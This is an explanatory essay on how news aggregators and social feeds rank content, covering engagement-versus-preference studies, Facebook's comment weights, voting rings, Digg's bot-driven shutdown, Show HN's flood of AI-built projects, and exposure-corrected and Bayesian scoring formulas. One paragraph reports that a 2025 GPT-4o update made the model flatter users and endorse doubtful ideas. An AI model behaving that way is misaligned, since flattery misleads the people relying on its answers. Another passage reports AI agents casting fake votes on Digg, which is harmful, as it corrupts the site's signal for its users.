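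The model proves what can happen, but it does not establish how large p is on any real site. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, which is open to dispute. The model concerns the length of visits, which neither Hacker News nor Reddit's classic formula uses for ranking, but votes can mislead in the same way if the impulsive self casts them. The model also helps explain the noprocrast setting on Hacker News, which lets readers arrange in advance for the site to cut the second phase short.

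Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to steer it towards what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, modelled what this takes when a user's reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. In one example, a person at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the person listens to ten songs on average once the singer comes on, but four when the music is calm. An algorithm that maximises listening will offer the singer unless the person accepts that offer less than 40% of the time.

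With each refusal, the listener gives up a little enjoyment of the singer now for a benefit that comes later. Shirali showed that listeners who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest are better off accepting what it offers. The horizon can be long, partly because other people do want the singer, and their behaviour shapes what the algorithm offers by default. Even a signal that takes a small extra effort, such as a click that brings the user no other benefit, can shorten the horizon considerably.

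These results apply to personalised feeds, such as Reddit's "For You" tab. Hacker News readers have fewer ways to influence what they see, because everyone gets the same front page and stories can't be downvoted. Skipping a tempting story doesn't lower its score.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' own ratings

The best-known test of whether a feed shows people what they say they want is Milli, Carroll and colleagues' 2025 audit of Twitter, now X, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then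 rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's selection made people feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. The researchers had expected these tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were similar when GPT-4, instead of the participants, judged the content of the tweets.

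Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Those experiments measured time on the whole site, so they don't establish that people spent the extra time on political tweets they would rather not have seen.

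The audit compared the two feeds at one moment, for a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Participants also had to consider every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because an algorithm's suggestions influence whom people follow. But both feeds reflected the same people's choices of whom to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference between the feeds.

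The result does not necessarily apply to news aggregators. Chan and colleagues found little evidence that a high share of toxic or removed comments helped posts rise in the ranking on r/popular.

### Counting comments

A comment takes more effort than a like, so it may seem a better sign that a post mattered to someone. Facebook acted on this idea in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges among friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively.

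According to internal documents about the change, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five points, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. The company's researchers warned that the change had unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because he worried that people would interact less.

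Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimised ranking, and that the company had a team working to limit this. A spokesperson later said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The spokesperson added that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Both sides could be right, because a ranking can promote angry posts without having caused the anger.

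The documents record what employees measured and believed, and outsiders could not repeat the measurements. In October 2021, the Washington Post also reported that Facebook began counting the angry-face reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut its weight to zero in 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active on the site as before.

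More recent evidence from X also suggests that replies are a worse guide than likes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts in these people's feeds. People's values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30) but to run against those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

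The participants' likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to disagree. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

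They have not tested this loop experimentally, and the evidence on replies is thin. The analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 actions by 149 participants, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, so there were probably just a few dozen replies. A post that clashes with a reader's values can also still be worth reading, because the reader may want to know what opponents think. Still, the finding supports Hacker News's practice of penalising stories with more comments than points, whereas Facebook's weights would have favoured those stories.

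### Experiments with altered feeds

Audits compare what different rankings select, but researchers have to change a ranking to learn how it affects people. Browser extensions now let them do this without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues used one on X for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days of seeing less of this content, people's feelings towards the two parties were about two points closer on a 100-point scale.

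The cleaner feed seems to have slightly reduced engagement on X. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who had it spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Milli and colleagues, citing the study before its journal publication, had said it found no reduction in liking and sharing.

A much larger experiment suggests that the relationship between engagement and value is less simple. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reputable outlets. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between parties, by 1.5 points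 on the same kind of scale.

If the platforms' own rankings maximised use, any change to them should have reduced it. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues point out that a platform may not have reached the point where anything better for society must be worse for business.

But people didn't like the altered feeds better. On an index of recent experiences on the platforms, the treated groups scored 0.038 standard deviations lower than the control group, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Most of the decline in the index came from two alternatives, one that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, possibly at the expense of posts they valued. These effects are small,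 and the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't automatically prefer a feed with less engagement bait.

Rankings may also change what people want. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithmic feed on for some people who had been using the chronological one, and off for others. A summary by Nature Asia reports that people switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or whom they followed. Clicks and survey answers are therefore harder to use as a fixed standard, since both may partly reflect what the feed has already shown people.

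### The case for trusting what people do

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they want may not predict what they do, and that their answers may be influenced by what they think the researcher hopes to hear. A reader might ask for more mathematics on the front page because they would like to be someone who reads it, and then never open any of it. A site that relied on such answers could end up with a front page that hardly anyone reads. Sites also have far more data on behaviour, because every visitor leaves some trace and few answer questions.

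It is also not obvious that the reflective self's preferences should always take priority. Someone who laughs at a cartoon has got something out of it, even if they would rank it below the theorem a week later. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count.

Milli and colleagues tested the alternative by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets according to whether the person wanted to see tweets like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people evidently don't dislike hostility when it is aimed at somebody else. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents in such a small set, so a real platform,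 with more to choose from, might do better.

People can also approve of things that mislead them. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short argumentative posts. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading three of the posts. Those who saw posts that their own political side had approved of ended up with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than people who saw any other selection, including a random one. They also rated the posts as more insightful, so asking them afterwards would have favoured the same misleading posts. Three posts are a very short feed, but the votes had few of the usual distortions.

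Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Small trials before the release had looked good because users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI did not isolate how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but people give it right after reading an answer, before they have found out whether the advice was any good.

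Ranking by what people do can partly reflect what they say they value, because some actions are more considered than others. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, and an upvote is much more like a like than a reply or a few seconds of lingering. This is a good reason for a news site to rank by votes rather than by clicks or comments. But upvotes may be less considered than likes, since people can usually read a whole post on X in the feed before liking it, while those who upvote an article on Reddit have often seen only the title.

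## How submitters, voting rings and bots adapt to the score

People who submit stories notice what gets votes and adjust. Because so many voters look only at the title, rewriting it is the easiest adjustment. A clearer title can raise the score and help readers find an article they would like, but a title that promises too much can also raise the score while wasting readers' time.

Submitters can just as easily choose when to post. In a quiet hour, a submission faces weaker competition and has a better chance of starting on the first page, which made a large difference in Stoddard's data. But fewer readers are around to cast the first votes, so the best hour is not obvious. These tactics involve no fake votes, but they make the score partly a measure of how good people are at submitting.

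Asking friends for votes goes further, and the Hacker News guidelines forbid it. If ten friends would have upvoted the story had they seen it, their votes arguably make up for bad luck on the page of new posts. But an equally good story by someone with fewer friends gets no such help. In a voting ring, members routinely upvote one another's submissions, whether or not they like them. Votes from bought or automated accounts contain no information about the story, only about who wants people to see it.

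### Why early votes are the ones to fake

A fake vote, like a real one, counts most when a story is new and has few other votes. Under the later Hacker News formula, a half-hour-old story with four upvotes ranks level with a five-hour-old story with 41.

Early votes are also the easiest to fake, because so few are needed. A Hacker News story becomes eligible for the main ranking after a handful of upvotes, which a few colleagues can supply. If it reaches the front page, ordinary readers may add more votes. In Glenski and Weninger's Reddit trial, a single random vote led some posts to gain more.

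Keeping a story ranked high with fake votes alone takes many more of them than getting it there. A Hacker News story with ten upvotes after one hour needs about 67 after five hours, and 226 after ten, to have the same score. Time decay is therefore a defence against small rings, though not against somebody with thousands of automated accounts. Ten people can get a story seen, but other readers have to like it, or at least its title, for it to stay. Small rings therefore probably affect mostly which of the decent stories people see, and rarely carry a terrible one to the top.

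### Digg's two months

Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought Digg in 2025 to revive it. The new site opened to the public on 14 January 2026. It promised discovery "built by communities, not by algorithms", in a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *Old Internet Hero Digg Reawakens, Betting on AI to Win Users Back* (2026). The company had expected fake accounts. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that Digg planned to combine several ways of verifying people and might require proof that they owned a product before they could post in some communities.

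On Friday, 13 March, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced that Digg was laying off most of its team, as Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported for Reuters. Visitors to the site found a letter from Mezzell in its place. (TechSpot (2026) dates the shutdown to 14 March.)

Digg's letter *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) describes how spammers arrived as soon as the beta opened, because they had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. A post could help them without getting any votes, since they wanted to influence Google's ranking. Within hours, the company also found what it called sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but this was not enough. Mezzell wrote that a site that can't trust its votes and comments has "lost the foundation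 a community platform is built on".

The letter's only measure of the problem is the number of banned accounts. The letter does not estimate what share of votes was fake or explain how Digg distinguished AI agents from simpler scripts. Bots were not the only reason for the closure. Mezzell wrote that the company had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities elsewhere, and had failed to find a product that enough people wanted. Mezzell is fairly frank about these other causes, even though a company might prefer to blame bots for its failure.

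A new site, like a new story, is probably easier to corrupt because it has few real votes. If a site gets 1,000 real votes a day, 500 fake ones make up a third of the total. If it gets 100,000, they make up about half a percent.

Digg returned in May 2026 in a very different form. 9to5Mac's *You can preview the new, new Digg after its takeover by bots* (2026) describes an aggregator of social media posts that starts with AI news and follows a thousand leading voices in the field. Fake accounts are much less useful on a site that relies on a chosen list of people, although marketers can still try to win those people over.

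### "Show HN" and cheap software

People use "Show HN" posts on Hacker News to present something they have made for others to try. Arthur Cnops's own project quickly disappeared from the first page of these posts in early 2026, so Cnops collected data to find out why. *Is Show HN Dead?* (Cnops, 2026) reports a steep rise in volume since 2023. In January 2026 there were about 4,800 Show HN posts, or 15.2% of all stories. About 37% of them never got beyond the one point every post starts with, compared with 26% of other stories, although Show HN posts had once done better than the rest. At busy times a post stayed on the first page of the category for an estimated 2.9 hours. The average post got 3.1 comments.

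Total submissions seem to have stayed roughly flat while projects took up a growing share of them. If 4,800 posts were 15.2% of the total, the site received about 31,600 stories that month, or 1,020 a day. Pith and Pip's count for the year to November 2025 works out to 1,054 a day, though the two counts may treat deleted posts differently.

Cnops called many of the new projects "vibecoded", meaning that their makers had described what they wanted and let an AI write the code, but the data don't show how many were. Around March 2026, dang wrote that people were submitting many generated projects, often with only generated code and a generated description. One commenter who checked the list of new posts saw only two projects that looked generated, and thought scam blog posts were the bigger problem. AI's role in the measured rise in posts and fall in scores is therefore an inference, but a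 plausible one, since moderators see the submissions every day and AI has made software much faster to write.

It is also unclear whether scores fell because readers had too many projects to look through or because the projects became less interesting. When a user asked whether the voting system was failing because good projects got lost among so many, dang replied, "Yes I believe that's it", but had also written that most of the generated projects were not that interesting. A post with one point could be a good project that readers missed or a dull one that they rightly ignored.

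Some commenters thought a finished project had lost its value as a signal. When software took weeks to build, a working program was evidence that its maker had thought hard about a problem and would be interesting to talk to. AI sped up the building but not the thinking. This resembles causal Goodhart, because the proxy (a working program) can now improve while the target (a maker with something to say) stays the same, even if nobody has bad intent.

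Moderators and users considered several remedies, and each had an obvious problem:

- **A review queue.** Experienced users would help newcomers improve their posts before publication. The commenter gwern objected that nobody would keep doing such skilled work for free on other people's self-promotion.
- **Publishing the prompts.** Makers would share their instructions to the AI, so that readers could see the human contribution. But a project may come out of hundreds of exchanges, and dang accepted that a full record might be too noisy to be worth reading.
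- **Barring new accounts.** In February, dang answered this suggestion with a counterexample, a new user's post about AsteroidOS 2.0 that had been on the front page for hours. Other users predicted that any minimum karma would lead people to post comments just to reach it, or to buy accounts that already had.

Moderators nonetheless chose a version of the third option. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reported on 9 March that dang was discussing a limit in a thread with more than 600 upvotes, which began as a request to stop new accounts from posting. The site then began to block some newcomers' Show HN posts, telling them that the restriction was temporary and advising them to get to know the community first. The restriction was still in force in June, when cskilbeck complained in *We're temporarily restricting Show HNs because of an influx* of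 spending 20 minutes on a post before finding out. Another user pointed out that cskilbeck's account was less than an hour old.

Hacker News also added a ban on generated comments to its written rules on 11 March, according to AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026). The rule is "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments", because the site is for conversation between humans. In 2025, dang had already written that generated comments had never been allowed, since long before ChatGPT, but was reluctant to add a formal rule because the community was handling the problem well.

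The ban did not cover linked articles. In July, dang wrote that most of the community seemed not to want to read AI-generated articles, and planned to ask users why they flagged a post, with "I think it's genai" as one option. In answer to a question, dang also said that ordinary voting is never enough.

### When everybody copies the winners

Writers can adapt to a ranking without fake votes by imitating whatever ranks well. One writer who does this may gain an advantage, but if everybody does it repeatedly, the features that used to indicate good work may no longer do so. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a population of writers, with a language model instead of voters ranking their work, to study AI search engines, which cite only some web pages in their answers.

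They took documents from six areas, including retail, news and debate, with 20 search queries in each and five to ten documents per query. The simulation then repeated the same steps for 20 rounds:

1. A language model ranks the documents for each query, five times in different random orders, and the program averages the ranks.
2. A simple statistical model looks at 25 measurable features of each document, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picks the five that best distinguish the top 10% from the rest.
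3. Another language model rewrites some of the lower-ranked documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, without changing the facts. A losing document has a 2/7 chance of being selected in each round, so one that never wins goes through this about six times. The winners stay as they are.

Every five rounds, a third language model scored each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The three models came from different companies so that the judge would be less likely to favour its own style. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those of human annotators.

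The rewriting model had instructions to make the documents look more like the winners, so the resemblance was bound to grow. The rank correlation between this resemblance and quality fell in every area over the 20 rounds. The drop averaged 0.068 and ranged from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages.

Repeatedly rewriting a text might weaken the correlation whatever the goal. To check this, the researchers repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen features as the goal. The table shows the correlation at the start and after 20 rounds.

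| Area | Copying the winners | Random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |

The correlation fell further in all three areas when documents copied the winners. The comparison is weakest for debate, where the correlation in the random version was already almost zero and had little room to fall.

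The documents did not get much worse or much more alike. Their average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. The result is close to Goodhart's original remark, because the statistical pattern weakened under pressure while quality stayed about the same. The pattern was weak from the start, with initial correlations of at most about 0.2. The researchers add that features they didn't measure may have affected both rank and quality.

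The simulation probably exaggerates how easily writers can adapt, because its writers learn exactly which features distinguish the winners, while someone studying the Hacker News front page has to guess. It also omits how human voters change, since its ranker stays fixed. dang described an arms race in which readers develop an "allergic" reaction to language that sounds generated, models learn to avoid that language, and readers adapt again. Voters who tire of a formula stop rewarding it, which limits how long it works. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens on a news site.

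### Coordination on behalf of others

Coordinated voting can also correct a ranking. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, studied campaigns in which people like or comment on posts they believe an algorithm suppresses. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence what other people see. The sample is small and the question covers more than organised campaigns, but the behaviour does not seem rare.

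In one model, a recommender estimates what each user would like from broad patterns of taste, and it can detect only the stronger patterns. Suppose 90 readers like the same ten popular books, and ten other readers like the same four niche books. If every liked book counts as 1 and every other book as 0, the strength of a pattern is the square root of the number of readers times the number of books. This is 30 for the popular books and about 6.3 for the niche ones. A recommender that can't detect patterns weaker than 8 will recommend the popular books to everybody, including the ten readers who don't want them.

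Some of the 90 can fix this by pretending to like one of the niche books. If they exaggerate enough, the recommender detects the niche pattern and gives the ten readers better recommendations, but if they overdo it, the recommender classifies them as niche readers and gives them worse ones. Fedorova and colleagues derived conditions under which some people gain and nobody loses. The participants' own recommendations don't improve, so they have to care at least slightly about the others. Shirali's listeners, by contrast, steer an algorithm for their own benefit. The platform also gains, whether it wants accurate recommendations or only more activity, even though the users may think of their campaign as a protest.

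The researchers also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015. Then they trained it again on altered data, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had added one of ten niche books and some earlier work by the same authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The experiment assumes more cooperation than most real campaigns could achieve.

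The theory applies to personalised feeds. On a shared front page, a campaign that lifts one story pushes another down for everybody, so someone usually loses. But both have a similar problem, because the voting records of a group that promotes neglected authors look much like those of a ring that promotes its own products.

### Defences and the people they catch by mistake

Software can look for voting rings by checking which accounts vote for the same stories more often than chance would explain. On a large site, some accounts will have many votes in common by chance. Suppose 10,000 people each upvote 20 of the same 1,000 stories at random. Two of them will have 0.4 upvoted stories in common on average. Any given pair is very unlikely to have five in common, but there are about 50 million pairs, and about 1,200 of them will have at least five in common by luck alone. Real people don't vote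 at random, and two enthusiasts for the same programming language may agree far more often. A site that requires eight matches before flagging a pair will avoid flagging nearly all the pairs that match by luck, but will also miss rings that coordinate on only a few stories.

Accounts that share a network address or vote within seconds of one another are better evidence of a voting ring. But colleagues in the same office also share an address, and may upvote the same story because one of them mentioned it. A false positive harms the voters and also the author, whose good story can lose rank because of who upvoted it. Hacker News's software seems to have wrongly penalised one of Shirriff's articles.

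A site can also hide what it has detected. If it tells spammers that it has blocked an account, they will open another, so Hacker News accepts suspected sockpuppet votes but doesn't count them. Reddit has long used vote fuzzing, showing slightly inaccurate vote totals so that someone who casts a test vote can't tell whether it counted. If the site draws a new random error each time the page loads, a spammer can reload it many times and average the totals to estimate the true one. Honest users also see the inaccurate numbers, and people whose votes the site discards by mistake may never find out, so they can't complain.

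Limits on accounts are easier to notice but also cause resentment. Hacker News slows down accounts that post too many low-quality comments too quickly or get into flamewars, as dang explained in a 2023 *Ask HN* thread. The user who had hit the limit had wondered whether moderators were punishing opinions they disliked. A minimum karma for Show HN would also affect honest people. One user in the February discussion opened a new account for each project, because presenting it from their usual account would reveal who had written years of pseudonymous comments.

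Readers who look for generated text make mistakes that are harder to settle. In the July thread on dang's plans, one user regretted writing a considerate reply to another after deciding that the other's comment was "clearly ai-written". The other user denied it, and neither could prove their claim. A flag for suspected AI text would be just as hard to verify.

Reddit's r/opensource shows how broad such restrictions can be. When its moderators banned AI projects in October 2026, they also added requirements that shut out many people who maintain software alone, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the rules cover a project's age, its number of contributors, its existing audience and whether its creator speaks English. After complaints,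 the moderators promised to revisit the rules.

These requirements are also proxies, and some are easy to fake. A spammer can invent contributors or buy an audience, while an honest developer who has worked alone on a useful program for years may not think to do either.

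## Correcting scores for exposure and small samples

Even without fake votes, stories collect votes under unequal conditions. For example, users submitted the essay *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI* to Hacker News three times over two days. The first two submissions received 6 upvotes between them, and the third received 437. The essay was the same each time, so most of the difference probably came from how many people saw it.

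Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* uses this example to argue that the site should rank stories by upvote rate instead of upvotes. A story's upvote rate is the votes it received divided by the votes an average story would have received with the same exposure. Hacker News doesn't publish exposure, so Quality News, the group's copy of the front page, estimates it from the votes that stories usually get at each rank.

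### Expected votes and the upvote rate

Social Protocols recorded the rank and score of stories every minute for several months. The change in a story's score over a minute shows roughly how many upvotes it received at that rank. Averaging these changes gives each rank's share of all upvotes on the site:

| Position | Upvotes per minute | Share of all upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st in the main ranking | 1.169 | 10.2% |
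| 2nd | 0.698 | 6.1% |
| 10th | 0.274 | 2.4% |
| 40th | 0.043 | 0.4% |
| 40th on the page of new posts | 0.0055 | 0.05% |

The top story gets about 27 times as many votes as the one in 40th place.

To find how many votes a story could expect in a given minute, Quality News multiplies the share for its rank by the number of upvotes on the whole site in that minute. In the minute from 11:08 UTC on 7 February 2023, users cast 9 upvotes across Hacker News. Suppose they cast another 5 in the next minute. A story that spent both minutes in first place then has

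expected votes = 0.102 × 9 + 0.102 × 5 = 1.428

Using the site's total votes corrects for the time of day, because a story shown at a quiet hour is expected to get fewer votes. If the story received 3 votes in those two minutes, its upvote rate is 3 / 1.428, or about 2.1.

This calculation can underrate top stories because the shares come from the stories that actually held each rank, and those in first place are probably better than average. If they typically have twice the appeal of an average story, only half of the 10.2% is due to the position, and a typical top story gets an upvote rate of 1 when it should get 2. A mediocre story that does as well as its neighbours on the page of new posts also gets a 1. Stoddard's related model largely avoids this problem by estimating quality and position together.

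Quality News then makes two adjustments. The first is for fatigue. The longer a story stays on the front page, the more of the people who see it have seen it before, so votes slow down even if the story is as appealing as ever. The adjustment is

adjusted expected votes = (1 − e^(−f × expected votes)) / f

where Social Protocols estimated f at about 0.0074. This hardly changes small numbers (10 expected votes become 9.6), but 100 become 71, and no story can exceed about 134. In this model, a story attracts votes at half its original rate once it has accumulated 93 expected votes, which takes about 80 minutes in first place.

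The second adjustment is for small numbers. Suppose that a story gets 3 votes during the same two minutes in 40th place, where it could expect only 0.056. Its upvote rate is 54, which says more about luck than about the story. Quality News therefore adds 2.3 to both numbers:

estimated upvote rate = (votes + 2.3) / (adjusted expected votes + 2.3)

The story in 40th place now has an estimated rate of 2.25, and the one in first place has 1.42. Votes in 40th place still count for more than votes in first place, but not absurdly more.

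### The proposed ranking formula

Social Protocols proposes to put the estimated upvote rate into the current Hacker News formula by replacing votes with age × rate:

score = (age × estimated upvote rate)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8

Multiplying by age makes sense because votes accumulate over time. A story with average exposure should therefore have votes roughly proportional to both its age and its rate.

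Suppose two stories are both three hours old. The first had a good position and received 60 votes, as many as expected. The second received 20 votes when 10 were expected. The current formula ranks the first story higher because it has three times as many votes. With both adjustments, the first has an estimated rate of 1.23 and the second 1.87, so the proposed formula scores the second about 40% higher.

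The formula would also favor untested stories, because it would give a story that nobody has seen an estimated rate of 2.3 / 2.3, or 1, the same as an average story. Without any votes, that story would climb for its first 1.6 hours and then rank level with an eight-hour-old story with an upvote rate of 2. Hacker News would probably have to keep requiring a few votes before a story can enter the main ranking, so early luck would still decide which stories get in.

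Nobody outside Hacker News can test the formula properly, because the site doesn't publish user flags or moderators' actions. Social Protocols tried to infer them from the gaps between stories' actual ranks and the formula's, but called the results questionable. Even complete records would not show how people would have voted if the page had been in a different order. The group therefore asked Hacker News to try the formula on an alternative front page. The group began publishing its code in August 2022, and a November 2024 copy of its *Quality News* (2022) still contains the request. No aggregator seems to have published a live test of ranking stories by exposure-corrected votes.

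### Three upvotes out of three

Small samples can make scores misleading even when exposure is not a problem. Suppose one comment has 3 upvotes and no downvotes, and another has 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes. Sorting by the share of upvotes ranks the first comment higher, at 100% against 90%, based on only three votes. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes, as Reddit's "hot" formula does, avoids this but favours items with many votes.

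Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommended a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample and calculates a range that probably contains the true share, the one that a very large number of voters would produce. The site then sorts comments by the lower end of this range:

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n)

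Here p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z sets the level of caution. For a 95% range, z is 1.96.

When all the votes are upvotes, the formula simplifies to n / (n + z²). The comment with 3 upvotes out of 3 votes scores 3 / 6.84, or 0.44. The comment with 90 out of 100 scores (0.9 + 0.019 − 0.062) / 1.038, or 0.83, so it ranks first. A comment with no downvotes would need 19 upvotes to overtake it.

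Reddit began using this method for its "best" comment order in 2009, after about six months of testing, according to Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009). Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, explained the change on Reddit's blog. He argued that the method corrects its own mistakes because a comment it overrates appears near the top, where it soon collects enough votes to show that it doesn't belong there. According to *New best comment sorting system*, the discussion forum Less Wrong later adopted the same order for comments but not for stories, expecting it to help good comments that arrive late.

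Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, was less sure that it needed the method. Questions there rarely have more than 30 answers, and people cast fewer downvotes because they lose reputation points for each one. Stack Overflow also worried that users would be confused to see an answer with a lower score above one with a higher score. With a plain vote count, readers can at least check the order.

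### Bayesian averages

*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012), by the same writer, calls the Wilson bound a "hack" that works because people like to see items at the top that are unlikely to be bad. A Bayesian method instead starts with a belief about a typical item, called a prior, and updates it as votes arrive. The simplest version, a Bayesian average, adds some imaginary votes to the real ones. Quality News does this by adding 2.3 to both a story's votes and its expected votes, as if every story had already received 2.3 votes when 2.3 were expected. Social Protocols estimated this number, which sets the strength of the prior, from its Hacker News data.

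Applying the same strength to the two comments gives each one 2.3 imaginary votes, though that number comes from stories and may not suit comments. If a typical comment gets 50% upvotes, 1.15 of those votes are upvotes, and if it gets 90%, 2.07 are.

| Comment | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound | Bayesian average, typical share 50% | Bayesian average, typical share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
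| 3 out of 3 | 100% | 44% | 78% | 96% |
| 90 out of 100 | 90% | 83% | 89% | 90% |

If the typical share is above about 76%, the comment with three votes ranks first. This is reasonable when nearly all comments are good, because three upvotes are then consistent with the site's usual pattern. The Wilson bound ranks that comment lower because it penalises uncertainty regardless of the typical share.

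A Bayesian method can be cautious too, but the site has to choose how cautious. Miller suggests treating ranking an item too high as five times worse than ranking it too low. With a prior that favors no particular share, this gives about 64% for the first comment and 86% for the second. The prior can also include other information, such as who wrote an item. That could help a reliable author's new post, but it would also give established users another advantage over newcomers.

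The Bayesian average performed best in the simulated comment section in *Comment ranking algorithms*. With three imaginary upvotes and three imaginary downvotes, it produced 0.878 upvotes per visitor. Reddit's method produced 0.836, slightly less than subtracting downvotes from upvotes. The simulation covered only a day, so comments had little time to recover from a low starting position.

### Giving untested stories a chance

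Munroe's argument applies only to overrated comments, which get more votes near the top and then fall. An underrated comment near the bottom gets few votes and stays there. A new comment with a single upvote has a Wilson bound of only 0.21. Lemmy's *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* (2019) rejects Reddit's method because it ignores time, so early comments collect the upvotes, especially in smaller communities, and later ones remain at the bottom.

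A site can't correct this from existing votes, because it has hardly any for the comments at the bottom. It has to collect more through *exploration*, which means placing items with few votes where people will notice them, to learn how good those items are. Statisticians study the trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler wants to play the machine that pays best, but can only find out which one that is by spending money on the others.

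Some bandit methods sort by the upper end of the Wilson range instead of the lower end. For the two comments, the upper ends are 1.00 and 0.94, so the one with three votes comes first. If it doesn't deserve that position, new votes narrow its range and it falls. Thompson sampling instead draws a random value for each comment from its range of plausible shares, with new draws for each reader, and sorts by those values. If all shares are assumed equally likely before any votes, the comment with three votes would come first for about 36% of readers.

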